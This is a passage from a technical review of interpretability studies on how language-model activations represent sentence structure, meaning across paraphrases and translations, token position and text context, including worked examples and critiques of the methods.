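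$$\text{Similarity}=1-\frac{1}{N^2}\left(\sum_{i,j:\,r^A_{ij}=1} r^B_{ij}+\sum_{i,j:\,r^B_{ij}=1} r^A_{ij}\right)$$

If the two collections are unrelated, the nearest neighbour in one has a random rank in the other, averaging *N*/2. Each sum has *N* terms and comes to about *N*²/2, so the score is about 0. If every nearest neighbour is the same in both collections, each rank is 1 and the two sums total 2*N*, so the score is 1 − 2/*N*, or 0.999 for 2,098 sentences.

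Unlike nearest-neighbour overlap, this score gives credit for near misses, so it can be high even if the exact neighbours rarely agree. A score of 0.7 means the nearest neighbour in one collection ranks about 315th on average among the 2,097 candidates in the other.

### Structure at every layer, meaning in the middle

In DeepSeek-V3, structural similarity exceeds 0.7 at every layer when the last six tokens are concatenated and 0.4 when they are averaged. Paraphrase similarity changes much more with depth. It is low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and clearly falls again only at the last layer.

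Comparing the heights of the two curves does not show whether structure or meaning matters more. In the structural test, each original has about 21 others with exactly the same template, so a layer can score well by grouping sentences by template. The paraphrase test has no groups of originals with the same meaning, so the nearest neighbour of a sentence about rules can at best be another sentence on a related subject.

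The low paraphrase similarity in early layers also depends on which tokens the researchers compare. They use the last three, roughly "observe the rules" in the original and "followed with care" in the paraphrase. These phrases share no words, although both full sentences contain "the rules" and "must". In early layers, the vectors mostly reflect the tokens themselves. By later layers, attention has had more chances to bring in information from the rest of the sentence, including the shared words. Part of the rise in similarity towards the middle layers could therefore come from shared vocabulary rather than shared meaning. However, translations produce a similar curve, so shared vocabulary is unlikely to be the main cause.

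For sentences with the same grammatical structure, similarity changes across layers in much the same way in all three models. For paraphrases, similarity peaks somewhere between the first and last layers in all three. Qwen2-7B's paraphrase curve resembles DeepSeek-V3's, but in Gemma-3-12B the peak comes much earlier and similarity then drops to its lowest value in the network.

### Removing the centroids

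Removing the syntactic centroids eliminated much of the structural similarity. With averaged tokens, removing mismatched centroids had a smaller effect at every layer, which is good evidence that the correct centroid contains something specific to its template. With joined tokens, the evidence is weaker in the middle layers, where removing mismatched centroids also lowered similarity strongly. Acevedo and colleagues do not explain why. One possible reason is the common mean vector. They subtract it in their later analyses but do not describe doing so for these curves.

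Removing the semantic centroids strongly lowered the similarity between paraphrases, mainly in the central layers. Removing mismatched centroids again had a smaller effect. Centroids from four languages worked about as well as those from six, so adding more languages would probably change little.

The researchers then removed semantic centroids from sentence pairs with the same grammatical structure, which hardly changed their similarity. Removing mismatched semantic centroids had about the same effect. Removing syntactic centroids from paraphrases noticeably lowered their similarity, especially in the central layers, though less than removing semantic centroids did. Mismatched syntactic centroids lowered it less than matching ones did.

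Acevedo and colleagues suggest that structure remains when meaning is removed, but that removing structure may also remove information relevant to meaning, such as a noun's position relative to the verb. They consider this asymmetry compatible with the view in linguistics that syntax is an autonomous part of language.

However, the two removals are not equivalent. The researchers translated only the originals, so they have no semantic centroid for the twins. They remove the original's meaning from both sentences, but the twin is about something else, so its own meaning remains. Even the "correct" semantic centroid is therefore mismatched for half of the sentences, which may help explain why the two kinds of removal had similar effects.

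### Template classification and paraphrase recall

Two further tests measure what information remains in an activation after a removal. In one, a linear classifier predicts which of the 96 templates a sentence has. In the other, the researchers rank all paraphrases by their cosine similarity to a sentence and count how often the correct one is in the top three. The table gives the best result over all layers, with template accuracy before the slash and paraphrase recall after it.

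| Centroid removed | DeepSeek-V3 | Qwen2-7B | Gemma-3-12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.85 / 0.85 | 0.82 / 0.91 | 0.86 / 0.55 |
| Semantic | 0.85 / 0.66 | 0.82 / 0.66 | 0.86 / 0.42 |
| Syntactic | 0.10 / 0.90 | 0.01 / 0.92 | 0.01 / 0.64 |
| Semantic, mismatched | 0.85 / 0.83 | 0.82 / 0.88 | 0.85 / 0.53 |
| Syntactic, mismatched | 0.81 / 0.85 | 0.79 / 0.90 | 0.78 / 0.54 |

Removing the semantic centroid lowers paraphrase recall in every model but leaves template accuracy unchanged. Removing the syntactic centroid reduces template accuracy to 0.10 in DeepSeek-V3 and to chance level in the other two models.

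The collapse in template accuracy shows that the classifier relies on the centroid directions, but the activations may still contain information about the template. The classifier learns each template from the twins, and the syntactic centroid of an original is the average of those same twins. Removing the centroid therefore cancels each sentence's component along the average training example of its own template but leaves its components along the other templates' averages, which almost forces the classifier to choose a wrong template. Another classifier, trained on activations after the removal, might still identify the template, perhaps even by detecting which component is missing.

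### Why removing structure can raise recall

Removing the syntactic centroid lowers paraphrase similarity on the rank-based score but raises paraphrase recall in all three models. Recall rises by 0.09 in Gemma-3-12B, 0.05 in DeepSeek-V3 and 0.01 in Qwen2-7B. The gain in Qwen2-7B may be chance, since each result comes from a single run and the best layer can differ from row to row.

If the removal had mainly destroyed information about meaning, recall should have fallen. A better explanation may be that the rank-based score depends only on whether the originals and the paraphrases are arranged in the same way, which can happen because their structures correspond.

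Suppose there are four original sentences, two active and two passive, and each has one paraphrase in the other voice. One coordinate of each activation is +1 for active sentences and −1 for passive ones. Each of the four meanings also has its own coordinate, which is 1 for the two sentences with that meaning and 0 for the others.

The two active originals are each other's nearest neighbours among the originals. Their paraphrases are both passive and are each other's nearest neighbours among the paraphrases. The same holds for the two passive originals and their active paraphrases, so the arrangements match perfectly. But the dot product of an active original with its own paraphrase is −1 + 1 = 0, while its dot product with the paraphrase of either passive original is 1 + 0 = 1. Recall fails because the search returns a paraphrase in the same voice instead of the one with the same meaning.

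If we set the voice coordinate of the originals to 0, each original has a dot product of 1 with its own paraphrase and 0 with the others, so recall is perfect. But the four originals are equally far apart, and their arrangement no longer matches that of the paraphrases.

The same could happen in the real data. ChatGPT had instructions to change the structure of every sentence, and if it changed sentences with the same template in similar ways, structure would raise the rank-based score and interfere with recall. The drop in paraphrase similarity would then be weak evidence that meaning depends on structure. Assigning the paraphrases' structures at random would test this.

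Simple overlap between the centroids is an unlikely explanation. After mean subtraction, a sentence's syntactic and semantic centroids have an average cosine of only 0.1, so removing one takes away about 1% of the other's squared length.

### Shares of an activation

The centroids also allow an estimate of how much of an activation is due to structure and meaning. The share along **S** is the squared cosine between **X** and **S**:

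$$\frac{(\mathbf{X}\cdot\mathbf{S})^2}{|\mathbf{X}|^2\,|\mathbf{S}|^2}$$

The share along **T** has the same form. Acevedo and colleagues first subtract the mean activation and remove the overlap between the centroids, so that they don't count the overlap twice. The structural share is larger in the early layers, and the semantic share is larger in the middle ones. Together they account for at most about 40% of the squared length in the middle layers.

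The other 60% must include much of what distinguishes English words from each other. Averaging over twins removes the particular words, and averaging over translations removes their English forms, so neither centroid can represent specific English words well. A single direction per feature would also struggle to capture two features of a few words each, and the researchers think their linear method probably misses parts of both structure and meaning.

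Very early in the training of Pythia-6.9B, syntactic centroids accounted for up to about half of the squared length, with a large increase by step 512 of 143,000. The semantic share grew later and more gradually, mostly in the central layers. The early peak calls for some caution because the activations of a barely trained model may vary in only a few directions. Many centroids would then lie close to those directions, including centroids of the wrong template, so the share along a mismatched centroid would be the natural baseline.

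### Word count and function words

All sentences that share a template have the same number of words, end in the same word class and have their function words in the same places. A twin matches its original in all these respects, so any of them could contribute to structural similarity.

Word count alone could produce a high score. Suppose a layer arranged sentences only by word count, and the five lengths from 6 to 10 were equally common. A sentence's nearest neighbour would have the same length, and so would the neighbour's twin. The twin would have a random rank within the closest fifth of the collection, or *N*/10 on average, so the similarity score would be 1 − 2/10 = 0.8. If half of the sentences had the same length and the rest were spread evenly over the other four, the score would be 0.69. The observed scores above 0.7 therefore do not prove that a layer represents anything more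 abstract than length.

Sentence length may affect these activations. In the neighbourhood statistics of Domenichelli and colleagues, the number of tokens was the most important feature in early layers. Joining the vectors of the last six tokens may add to this effect. With one token per word, those tokens cover all of a six-word sentence but only the fifth to tenth words of a ten-word sentence.

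Removing the centroid of a randomly chosen template does not rule out length as a cause, because that template often has a different number of words. A stricter control would remove the centroid of a different template with the same length and final word class.

Function words raise a similar problem. In "We must carefully observe the rules", three of the six words belong to small classes (pronouns, modal verbs and determiners). Other sentences with this template are likely to repeat some of them in the same positions, as "We can barely see the stars" repeats "we" and "the". These words could affect the score even though originals and twins have few words in common. If "the" makes sentences more similar among the originals and also among the twins, the score rises.

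The template classifier provides some evidence that length is not the only cause. A classifier given only the number of words could identify at most five of the 96 templates, but the template classifier reaches an accuracy of 0.85 using only the last three tokens. "The weary traveler stopped at an inn" and "They were constantly monitored within the system" both end in a preposition, a determiner and a noun, so telling such templates apart requires information about earlier words. But a classifier can use differences that have little effect on distances, so its accuracy does not show how much of the 0.7 comes from length.

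Caucheteux and colleagues tested the effect of length more directly. When they replaced their structurally matched sentences with random Wikipedia sentences of the same length, GPT-2's activations predicted brain responses less well. Structure therefore mattered beyond length in GPT-2, at least for predicting brain responses.

Even if length were held constant, sentences built from the same template would share word order as well as grammatical structure. In *Probing Syntax in Large Language Models*, Diego-Simón, Chemla and colleagues (2025) found that structural probes, which are linear maps trained so that distances between word activations match distances in the grammatical tree, tend to link words that are close together in the sentence. Placing adverbs between a subject and its verb, as in "The mouse quickly and silently moves", lowered accuracy on the subject–verb link by about 0.4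 once the two were three words apart. On ordinary text, the probes still found grammatical links far more accurately than raw activation distances did. Sentences with the same template also have the same classes of words next to each other, so their activations could be similar for that reason, even if they did not represent the tree.

Models appear to represent some grammatical relations more abstractly. *Different types of syntactic agreement recruit the same units* (2026) reports that subject-verb agreement and determiner-noun agreement involve overlapping sets of units in seven models. These units respond consistently across sentences, and the models' performance depends on them.

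### Who did what to whom

Paraphrase similarity is a limited measure of meaning. A model may be able to match "The rules must be followed with care" to "We must carefully observe the rules", among some 2,000 unrelated sentences, just by representing that both are about following rules. A harder test uses sentences that have the same words in different roles.

For *Do Large Language Models know who did what to whom?*, Denning, Guo and colleagues (2025) wrote 94 simple sentences and four variants of each. In the table, *b* is the similarity of the least similar pair, and *w*, *s* and *r* are the amounts that shared words, shared structure and shared roles would add to similarity if their effects were additive.

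| Compared with "The lawyer saved the author" | Shared features | Similarity |
|---|---|---|
| The author saved the lawyer | Words, structure | *b* + *w* + *s* |
| The author was saved by the lawyer | Words, roles | *b* + *w* + *r* |
| The attorney rescued the writer | Structure, roles | *b* + *s* + *r* |
| The attorney was rescued by the writer | None | *b* |

Average cosine similarity fell in this order in BERT, GPT-2, Llama-2-7B and Persimmon-8B, and every difference was statistically significant. If the effects are additive, the first two rows imply that *s* is greater than *r*, and the second and third that *w* is greater than *s*, so shared words mattered most, followed by structure and then roles. People, by contrast, rated the two variants with the original roles about equally similar to the original sentence, and the two with reversed roles about equally dissimilar.

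Denning and colleagues report that a sentence's activation is more similar to that of the same sentence with its roles reversed than to that of a passive with the same meaning. Their main figures are for the last layer, but they report that this critical result holds across layers. They read the activation at the final full stop, or at a special marker in BERT, and averaging over all tokens gave the same conclusions. They also standardized each coordinate, so a few outlier dimensions cannot account for the result.

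The effect of structure again includes the effects of function words and length. The passive adds "was" and "by", so it is two words longer than the original, while the sentence with reversed roles contains the same words as the original. An active sentence with two extra function words, such as "The lawyer has now saved the author", would help separate these effects.

In a second experiment, the researchers used 1,200 sentences in 12 structures, such as "The man gave the woman the milk" and "It was the woman who was given the milk by the man". Similarity fell as the number of structural differences between two sentences rose from one to three, whether or not the roles matched. Shared roles had a small or inconsistent effect. Among pairs with no structural difference by the researchers' count, those with reversed roles were more similar than those with the same roles, but this comparison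 is biased because the reversed pairs include sentences that are identical except for two swapped nouns. Pairs with the same roles can't be that close, since they must differ in which part of the sentence they emphasize.

BERT's attention weights nonetheless contained information about roles. A classifier that used the attention weights of one head in layer 11 could tell matching from reversed roles 79% of the time, even in sentence structures it had not been trained on. When activations were used instead, accuracy was mostly below 60%. BERT can therefore compute who did what without this greatly affecting how similar its sentence activations are.

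### Rearranging a shared vocabulary

In *When word order matters*, Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki (2025) tested a wider range of changes with 108 handcrafted sentences, divided into six sets of 18. Sentences within a set share most of their words. One set starts from "The cameraman brought the equipment to the director". Some variants add a time or place, others replace a key word, and the "swapped" variants exchange roles, for example by having the director bring the cameraman to the equipment. All the sentences are active and have a single clause, so their grammar varies much less than in the study by Acevedo and colleagues.

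A group of 502 people rated how similar the sentences in each pair were. The researchers correlated these ratings with similarities from several models, controlling for differences in sentence length. The word average ignores word order. The role-based model compares the agent of one sentence with the agent of the other, the verb with the verb, and so on. The transformer figures are averages over five models, several of which were specially trained for sentence similarity.

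| Model | All pairs | Pairs within a set |
|---|---|---|
| Average of fixed word vectors | 0.510 | 0.437 |
| Transformer sentence vectors | 0.568 | 0.639 |
| Role-based model | lower than the transformers | 0.698 |
| GPT-4, asked for a rating | 0.616 | 0.838 |

Over all 5,778 pairs, the word average matches human judgments nearly as well as the transformers do, because most pairs come from different sets and have few words in common. Across the 918 pairs within sets, the transformers do much better than the word average, so their vectors reflect more than vocabulary. But the scatter plots show that one of the five transformers, OpenAI's sentence embeddings, still makes swapped sentences more similar than people judge them to be. GPT-4's direct ratings match human judgments best. Like the BERT attention head, this result suggests that a model can use information about roles that has little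 effect on the similarity of its sentence vectors.

Fodor and colleagues also compared each layer of Llama 3 with brain scans of 30 people who read the sentences. Within the sets, the correlation was strongly negative at layers 0 and 1, slightly positive at layers 2 and 3, and moderately negative from layer 4 onwards. These values are hard to interpret as a measure of meaning, because human similarity ratings had almost no correlation with the brain data on the same pairs.

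The brain scans show that sentence length and appearance can easily distort a layer profile. Across all pairs, Llama 3 matched the brain best at layer 2. When the researchers also controlled for similarity in the visual cortex, the best match moved to around layer 28. The similarity tables of the early layers resembled those for sentence length and visual similarity, so the peak at layer 2 probably came from the sentences' length and appearance on the screen.

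## The same meaning in different languages and in images

Translations are a stricter test than paraphrases of whether shared meaning makes activations similar, because a translation shares almost no words with the original, especially in another script, while a paraphrase often shares a few. Wolfram and Schein found that activations for English and German versions of the same passages match best in the middle layers, but they used the activation at the last token, which is often the same punctuation mark in both languages.

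Acevedo and colleagues (2025) avoided this problem. They ran 1,000 to 3,000 pairs of sentences through DeepSeek-V3, each pairing an English sentence of 40 to 80 tokens from a novel with its translation into Spanish, Italian, German, French, Dutch or Hungarian. They also compared images with other images and with captions.

### Information Imbalance

Their measure, Information Imbalance, comes from *Ranking the information content of distance measures* (2021). It shows how well closeness in one set of activations predicts closeness in another. It uses the same ranks as the similarity score for paraphrases, but in one direction at a time. If *X* is the English set, *Y* the Italian set and *N* the number of pairs, the imbalance from *X* to *Y* is a scaled average of the ranks in *Y* of nearest neighbours in *X*:

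$$\Delta(X\to Y)=\frac{2}{N(N-1)}\sum_{i,j:\,r^X_{ij}=1} r^Y_{ij}$$

The imbalance from *X* to *Y* is close to 0 if neighbours in *X* are also neighbours in *Y*, and about 1 if *X* predicts nothing about *Y*. The paraphrase score is essentially one minus the average of the imbalances in the two directions.

That average hides any difference between the directions. Suppose *y* = *x*², with *x* spread evenly between −1 and 1. Points with similar *x* have similar *y*, so the imbalance from *x* to *y* is close to 0. But points with similar *y* have opposite values of *x* half the time, so the imbalance from *y* to *x* is about 0.67. A symmetric measure gives one intermediate number, which two equally noisy copies of the same data could also produce.

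Acevedo and colleagues tested the measure on random data. They drew vectors *X* with ten independent, normally distributed coordinates and computed *Y* = *BX* + noise, where the rank of the matrix *B* determines how many independent directions of *X* remain in *Y*. The imbalance from *X* to *Y* was clearly lower than the reverse, correctly identifying *X* as more informative. Nearest-neighbour overlap, RSA and centered kernel alignment (CKA), which like RSA compares two tables of pairwise similarities, detected the loss of information but did not show which set had lost it.

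In another test, *Y* was a part of *X*. The two directions differed visibly with 100 coordinates but only slightly with 100,000. A small asymmetry between high-dimensional activations could therefore reflect a large difference in content.

### Translations in DeepSeek-V3

Sentences in these novels usually end in a full stop, with or without a quotation mark after it, and translators tend to preserve the difference. If half the sentences ended in a quotation mark, a layer that encoded only whether the mark was present would have an imbalance of 0.5, well below the value of 1 for unrelated data. Acevedo and colleagues removed this influence completely by dropping the last two tokens, since DeepSeek-V3 processes text from left to right and later tokens cannot affect the activations of earlier ones. An opening quotation mark can still affect the activations that remain.

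Imbalance between English and Italian was highest in the first layers, fell to its minimum near the middle of the network and stayed low for much of the second half. It then rose again, though translations still matched better in the last layer than in the first. The curves for Spanish, Dutch, German and French were nearly the same, and the curve for Hungarian had the same shape with higher values.

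Shared meaning is a natural explanation for the low imbalance, but it could also arise because sentences from the same novel share characters, setting and style, as do their translations. If the sentences came in equal numbers from ten novels, a layer that encoded only the novel would have an imbalance of 0.1. Shuffling the translations raised the imbalance to about 1, but shuffling across all the books breaks the match between novels as well as the match between sentences. Shuffling only within each novel would keep the match between novels, and so separate the two explanations.

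In Qwen3-8B, the researchers found similar curves for twelve languages, including Russian and Chinese, which makes shared spelling less of a concern. Languages with more online content matched English better. The correlation between online content and minimum imbalance was −0.86, excluding Chinese, whose online content the researchers think their source underestimates. Including Chinese weakens the correlation to −0.56 (p = 0.06).

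In the middle layers, English activations predicted Italian activations just as well as the reverse. In the last quarter of DeepSeek-V3's layers, English activations were the better predictors, and this was also true when English was paired with the other languages. The researchers suggest that English activations are more informative in these layers, perhaps because English dominates the training data.

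### How many tokens hold the meaning

Nearest-neighbour overlap between English and Italian peaked at about 0.4 for the average of the last 20 tokens, compared with 0.2 for the same tokens concatenated and 0.1 for a single token. Acevedo and colleagues conclude that information about meaning is spread over many tokens.

This could mean that each token holds a different part of the meaning or that many tokens hold much the same information. An average of 20 tokens would do better in either case, since it collects the parts and reduces noise. The researchers measured how well the last token's activation predicts those of earlier tokens in the same sentence. In the first layers, it predicted almost nothing about a token five places back. Prediction was best between about 60% and 90% of the way through the network, roughly where translations also match well. Tokens at these depths therefore share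 information, although it could concern the book or the style as well as the sentence's meaning.

When the researchers joined the token vectors, CKA showed very high similarity between translations in the early layers, while the two neighbour-based measures showed little. The joined vectors have more than 140,000 coordinates, and the researchers think the high CKA values are an artifact of this size.

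### Images and captions

For images, Acevedo and colleagues used two transformers, image-gpt and DinoV2. Image-gpt is trained to predict the next pixel of an image, much as a language model predicts the next token. DinoV2 is trained to give matching outputs for altered versions of the same image. They ran 1,000 pairs of photographs of the same kind of thing, such as two accordions, through each model. They also compared photographs with captions, each of which combined five people's descriptions. For the captions, they used DeepSeek-V3's activations about 60% of the way through the network. The table gives the lowest imbalance at any layer of the image model.

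| Image model | Two images of one class | Caption to image | Image to caption |
|---|---|---|---|
| DinoV2 | 0.35 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Image-gpt | 0.65 | 0.40 | 0.60 |

Pairs of images matched best at the last layer of DinoV2, but about 42% of the way through image-gpt, whose imbalance then rose to 0.85 by the last layer. Almost the same layers were best for predicting images from captions. This suggests that shared meaning declines in late layers because of the task of predicting what comes next. DinoV2 has no such task, and its similarity keeps increasing to the end. But the two models also differ in architecture and training data, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of the task.

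Captions predicted images better than images predicted captions. This may be because similar captions usually describe similar scenes, while two photographs can be neighbours because of their colours or composition, which a caption may not mention.

A caption and a photograph have no words or pixels in common, so a match between their activations is good evidence of shared content. An imbalance of 0.10 means that when two captions are nearest neighbours, the photograph for one ranks, on average, 5% of the way down the list of the other photograph's neighbours. The shared content may be coarse, because two models that only sorted their inputs into the same ten equally common subjects would also score 0.10.

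### Features active in several languages

Anthropic researchers measured the similarity of translations by counting shared features instead of comparing whole activations. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), they used features from a cross-layer transcoder, a relative of the sparse autoencoder whose features reproduce the outputs of a model's MLPs. They ran paragraphs on many topics through Claude 3.5 Haiku, along with French and Chinese translations. If *A* and *B* are the sets of features active anywhere in a paragraph and in its translation, their overlap is

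$$\frac{|A\cap B|}{|A\cup B|}$$

For each layer, the researchers measured the overlap between the features active on a paragraph and those active on its translation, and compared it with the overlap for unrelated paragraphs in the same two languages. Features in the first and last layers were mostly specific to one language, while those in the middle were more often shared. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) reports that the proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model. The difference between the two models was especially large for languages with different scripts.

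Some shared features affect the model's answers. The researchers asked Claude for the opposite of "small" in English, French and Chinese. They then suppressed the antonym features and activated synonym features found with an English prompt. Claude answered with a synonym in the language of each request. The researchers had to set the features to six times their usual strength, so the experiment is better evidence of what the features can do than of how much they normally contribute.

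A feature can also be active in many languages without representing what a text is about. *Discovering Cross-Language Reasoning Invariance in LLMs with Geometry-Invariant Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) examined the features most consistently active across six languages just before a numerical answer. Many of them responded to full stops and colons. The baseline of unrelated paragraphs matters because those paragraphs contain full stops too.

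### Why overlap grows with text length

In a follow-up in *Circuits Updates*, Jermyn and Gurnee (2025) found that the overlap between translations increases with the length of the text. They considered two explanations. The overlap might come mainly from activity unrelated to meaning, such as weak, spurious activations or features for a token's position in the text. Or the model might build a fuller representation as it processes more text, and this representation might be more similar across languages.

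Longer texts can also raise the score because they activate more features, so more are shared by chance. Suppose a layer has 1,000 features and two unrelated texts each activate 100 at random. They share 10 on average, out of about 190 active in either text, so the overlap is about 0.05. If longer texts activate 500 features each, they share about 250 out of 750, and the overlap is about 0.33. *Post-Hoc Sparse Coding of Latent Communication Between Vision-Language Model Agents* (2026) describes this problem in its own data, where pooled feature sets from different tasks had an average overlap of 0.906 but only 50 of 4,096 features were ever active.

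Jermyn and Gurnee compared single sentences to remove the effect of length. They took English paragraphs with French translations and measured the overlap between the English and French versions of the first sentence, then of the last. Last sentences aren't longer than first sentences on average, so spurious activity should affect both about equally. The last sentences usually had the higher overlap, which supports the second explanation.

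Overlap between translations increased from the first sentence to the last, but position could have caused this if many features became active late in any text. To check, the researchers repeated the comparison with unrelated English and French sentences. If late position raised overlap, unrelated last sentences should have overlapped more than unrelated first sentences, but they overlapped less. One plausible reason is that all openings activate some of the same features, such as those for the start of a text.

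Together, the two tests are good evidence against spurious or position-related activity as the main cause. But they do not show that the model represents the last sentence itself more fully. Both versions of the paragraph have established the same subject before the last sentence, and features for that subject may still be active. First sentences also introduce a topic, while last sentences often comment on it. A better test would place the same sentence at the start of a text, after a related passage, and after an unrelated passage of equal length. Jermyn and Gurnee tested only English and French, and they present their results as preliminary.

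### Detecting the language in every layer

Martins and Dunn (2026), in *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, found that activations in the middle layers still differ by language, even if those layers represent meaning in a form common to many languages. They ran 400,000 sentences from the European Parliament, each in Portuguese, Spanish and French, through Llama 3.2 1B and averaged the activations for each language. At layers 1, 8 and 16, 98 to 99% of sentences were closest to the average for their own language. A classifier for about 200 languages also did nearly as well at layer 8 as at the first layer, with average F1 scores (which combine precision and recall) of 0.88 and 0.91.

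Martins and Dunn conclude that language is the major factor organizing activations at every layer, but their centroid test shows only that language is easy to detect. Suppose meaning varies independently in 100 directions, with a standard deviation of 1 in each, and the centroids of two languages are 5 apart. A sentence is closer to the wrong centroid only if its meaning moves it more than 2.5 standard deviations toward that centroid, so the test is right 99.4% of the time. But a translation with exactly the same meaning is only 5 away from the original, while a typical sentence in the original's own language is about 14 away. Language accounts for just 6% of the variance in this example.

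The centroids may also reflect more than language. When Martins and Dunn tested news sentences, 97% of those with a clearly Portuguese context were closest to the French centroid at the last layer. The centroids came from parliamentary text and apparently do not transfer well to news sentences at that layer. *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?* (2026) notes a general concern that such measures can confuse language with script, tokenization or type of text.

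In *LASA*, Yang, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared language and meaning more directly in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They grouped the activations of translated requests first by language and then by meaning, with all translations of a request in one group, and calculated a silhouette score for each grouping. If *a* is an activation's average distance to others in its group and *b* is its average distance to the nearest other group, the score is (*b* − *a*) divided by the larger of the two. The score for language was high in early and late layers and low in the middle layers. The score for meaning was low in early and late layers and high in the middle layers, where activations grouped more clearly by meaning than by language.

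Holmström, Bollmann and Kuhlmann (2026), in *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures*, found both effects in the same models. They ran 1,012 sentences in ten languages through 21 models and scored how often a token's five nearest neighbours came from other languages, and how many other languages were represented among them. This mixing peaked in the middle layers of the multilingual BLOOM, Qwen3 and SmolLM3 models, except the smallest BLOOM model. The score peaked at 0.63 in Qwen3-8B but only 0.15 in OPT-6.7B, which learned mostly from English text.

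In the same middle layers, two directions contained 98% of the variance in Qwen3-8B's activations. A classifier restricted to those two directions identified the language no better than chance, but one that used the remaining directions was 96 to 99% accurate. The activations therefore still encoded the language, in directions that contribute little to the overall variance. Some of the mixing may come from tokens that are identical in several languages, such as commas and numbers, but these shared tokens do not readily explain why the mixing peaks in the middle layers.

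Models can develop shared activations without translations in their training data. *On the limited utility of parallel data for learning shared multilingual representations* (2026) compared models trained on Finnish and English with different amounts of translated text. In every model, the share of neurons that responded to both languages peaked at close to 60% in layers 14 and 15, and neurons specific to one language were mainly in the first and last few layers.

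### Separating concept from language

Mathewson (2026), in *Universal Conceptual Structure in Neural Translation*, used a factorial design to estimate how much meaning and language each contribute to the variance in last-layer activations. The design crossed 101 basic concepts, such as "water" and "dog", with 135 languages. The model was the encoder of NLLB-200, a translation system that converts a source text into activations before another network writes the translation. Mathewson entered each word alone and in the English sentence "I saw a … near the river", then averaged the activations of the word's own tokens.

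| Input | Concept | Language | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word alone | 44.7% | 25.7% | 29.6% |
| Word in an English sentence | 64.4% | 3.8% | 31.8% |

The contribution of language depends heavily on context. Putting every word in an English sentence gives the inputs in all 135 languages some shared context, so 3.8% probably understates the effect of language in ordinary text. Even without the surrounding sentence, concept accounts for more of the variance than language does. The interaction between concept and language includes real differences in meaning between a word and its translations, as well as the effects of poor translations and of words that the model represents badly.

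Mathewson also tracked words from 39 of the languages through the encoder's 12 layers, placing each word in the same English sentence. The average cosine similarity between translations of a word rose from 0.35 at the first layer to 0.86 at the eleventh, then fell to 0.80 at the last. Between the seventh and eleventh layers, similarity increased specifically for words with the same meaning. The average distance between translations fell from 0.240 to 0.136, while the average distance between concepts hardly changed (0.466 to 0.462). If the shared sentence had made all words more alike, the distance between concepts would have fallen too.

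The decline at the last layer was largest for pronouns (0.15) and verbs (0.09). Several concrete nouns, including "rain", "tree" and "dog", continued to converge. Mathewson suggests that the encoder's last layer adds grammatical details, such as person and number, for use in the translation.

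## Position in the text, subject matter and outlier dimensions

Two unrelated words can have similar activations because they both come third in their texts or come from the same article. Position and subject matter can also distort comparisons of words and sentences. For example, sentences built on one template usually end at the same position, and two uses of "bank" in the financial sense often come from texts on the same subject, so their activations may be similar for reasons other than shared structure or meaning.

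### Splitting activations into position and context

Song and Zhong (2024), in *Uncovering hidden geometry in Transformers via disentangling position and context*, measured both effects in GPT-2, BERT, BLOOM and Llama 2. They sampled 6,400 sequences, mostly of 512 tokens, from web pages, Wikipedia and computer code. They call each whole sequence a context, and write the activation at position *t* of context *c* as

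$$\mathbf{h}_{c,t}=\boldsymbol{\mu}+\mathbf{pos}_t+\mathbf{ctx}_c+\mathbf{resid}_{c,t}$$

Here **μ** is the mean of all the activations at that layer. With *C* contexts of *T* tokens each, the next two parts are averages with **μ** subtracted:

$$\mathbf{pos}_t=\frac{1}{C}\sum_{c}\mathbf{h}_{c,t}-\boldsymbol{\mu}\qquad\qquad \mathbf{ctx}_c=\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t}\mathbf{h}_{c,t}-\boldsymbol{\mu}$$

**resid** is what remains after removing these three parts. The table shows one coordinate of the activations for two invented texts of three tokens each.

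| | Position 1 | Position 2 | Position 3 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bread recipe | 12 | 7 | 5 | 8 |
| Court report | 6 | 5 | 1 | 4 |
| Average | 9 | 6 | 3 | 6 |

The overall mean is 6. The position parts are +3, 0 and −3, and the context parts are +2 for the recipe and −2 for the court report. For the recipe's first token, the mean and these parts add up to 6 + 3 + 2 = 11. Its actual value is 12, so its remainder is +1. Over all six tokens, position accounts for 56% of the variation, context for 38% and the remainder for 6%.

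The remainder matters much more in real data. Each cell of the table contains a single token, so the remainder includes the word's identity as well as any interaction between position and context. Song and Zhong note that it is not negligible but don't analyse it in detail.

### The curve of positions

The position part changes smoothly from one token to the next, so it is similar for nearby tokens. Plotted along its two main directions, it forms a curve, often a spiral. Song and Zhong estimate that it occupies about 11 dimensions in GPT-2, whose activations have 768. The curve also appears when BLOOM processes random tokens, so it doesn't depend on the text making sense.

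The relative size of the position part is its largest singular value (its overall strength along its strongest direction) divided by that of the activations with **μ** subtracted. On web text, this ratio changes with depth as follows.

| Model | Input | Layer 3 | Layer 6 | Layer 9 | Layer 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 | 1.000 | 0.989 | 0.981 | 0.841 | 0.075 |
| BERT | 0.465 | 0.759 | 0.973 | 0.901 | 0.596 |

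GPT-2 and BERT both add a learned position vector to each token's embedding. BLOOM and Llama 2 do not, and their ratios start at 0.012 and 0.038. BLOOM's rises to 0.589 by the end, but Llama 2's never exceeds 0.154 on web text. Song and Zhong suggest that GPT-2 no longer needs positional information in its last layer, where its ratio is lowest.

The ratio can be close to 1 even when position accounts for only a small share of the total variance. Suppose position contributes a variance of 10 along one direction, and everything else contributes a variance of 1 along each of 100 directions, including that one. The ratio is then √(10/11), or 0.95, although position accounts for only 10/110, or 9%, of the total variance. The table therefore shows that position dominates the strongest direction in GPT-2 up to about layer 8, but not how much it raises the similarity of two typical tokens.

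The context parts form clusters, which become clearer in deeper layers. On web text, the average cosine similarity between two context parts was 0.44 within a cluster and 0.10 between clusters in GPT-2, and 0.43 and 0.17 in Llama 2. Song and Zhong interpret the clusters as topics, but the four clusters in their plots correspond to the four documents they sampled, so they may also reflect a shared author, names or format.

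If the position and context parts of activations are at right angles, their effects on the dot product of two activations add up. This is a good approximation for GPT-2 and BERT, where the reported cosines between position and context parts are about 0.04 to 0.05, below the random baseline of about 0.1. In Llama 2 the cosines are 0.19 to 0.32, so the two effects are harder to separate.

### Position in models with rotary encoding

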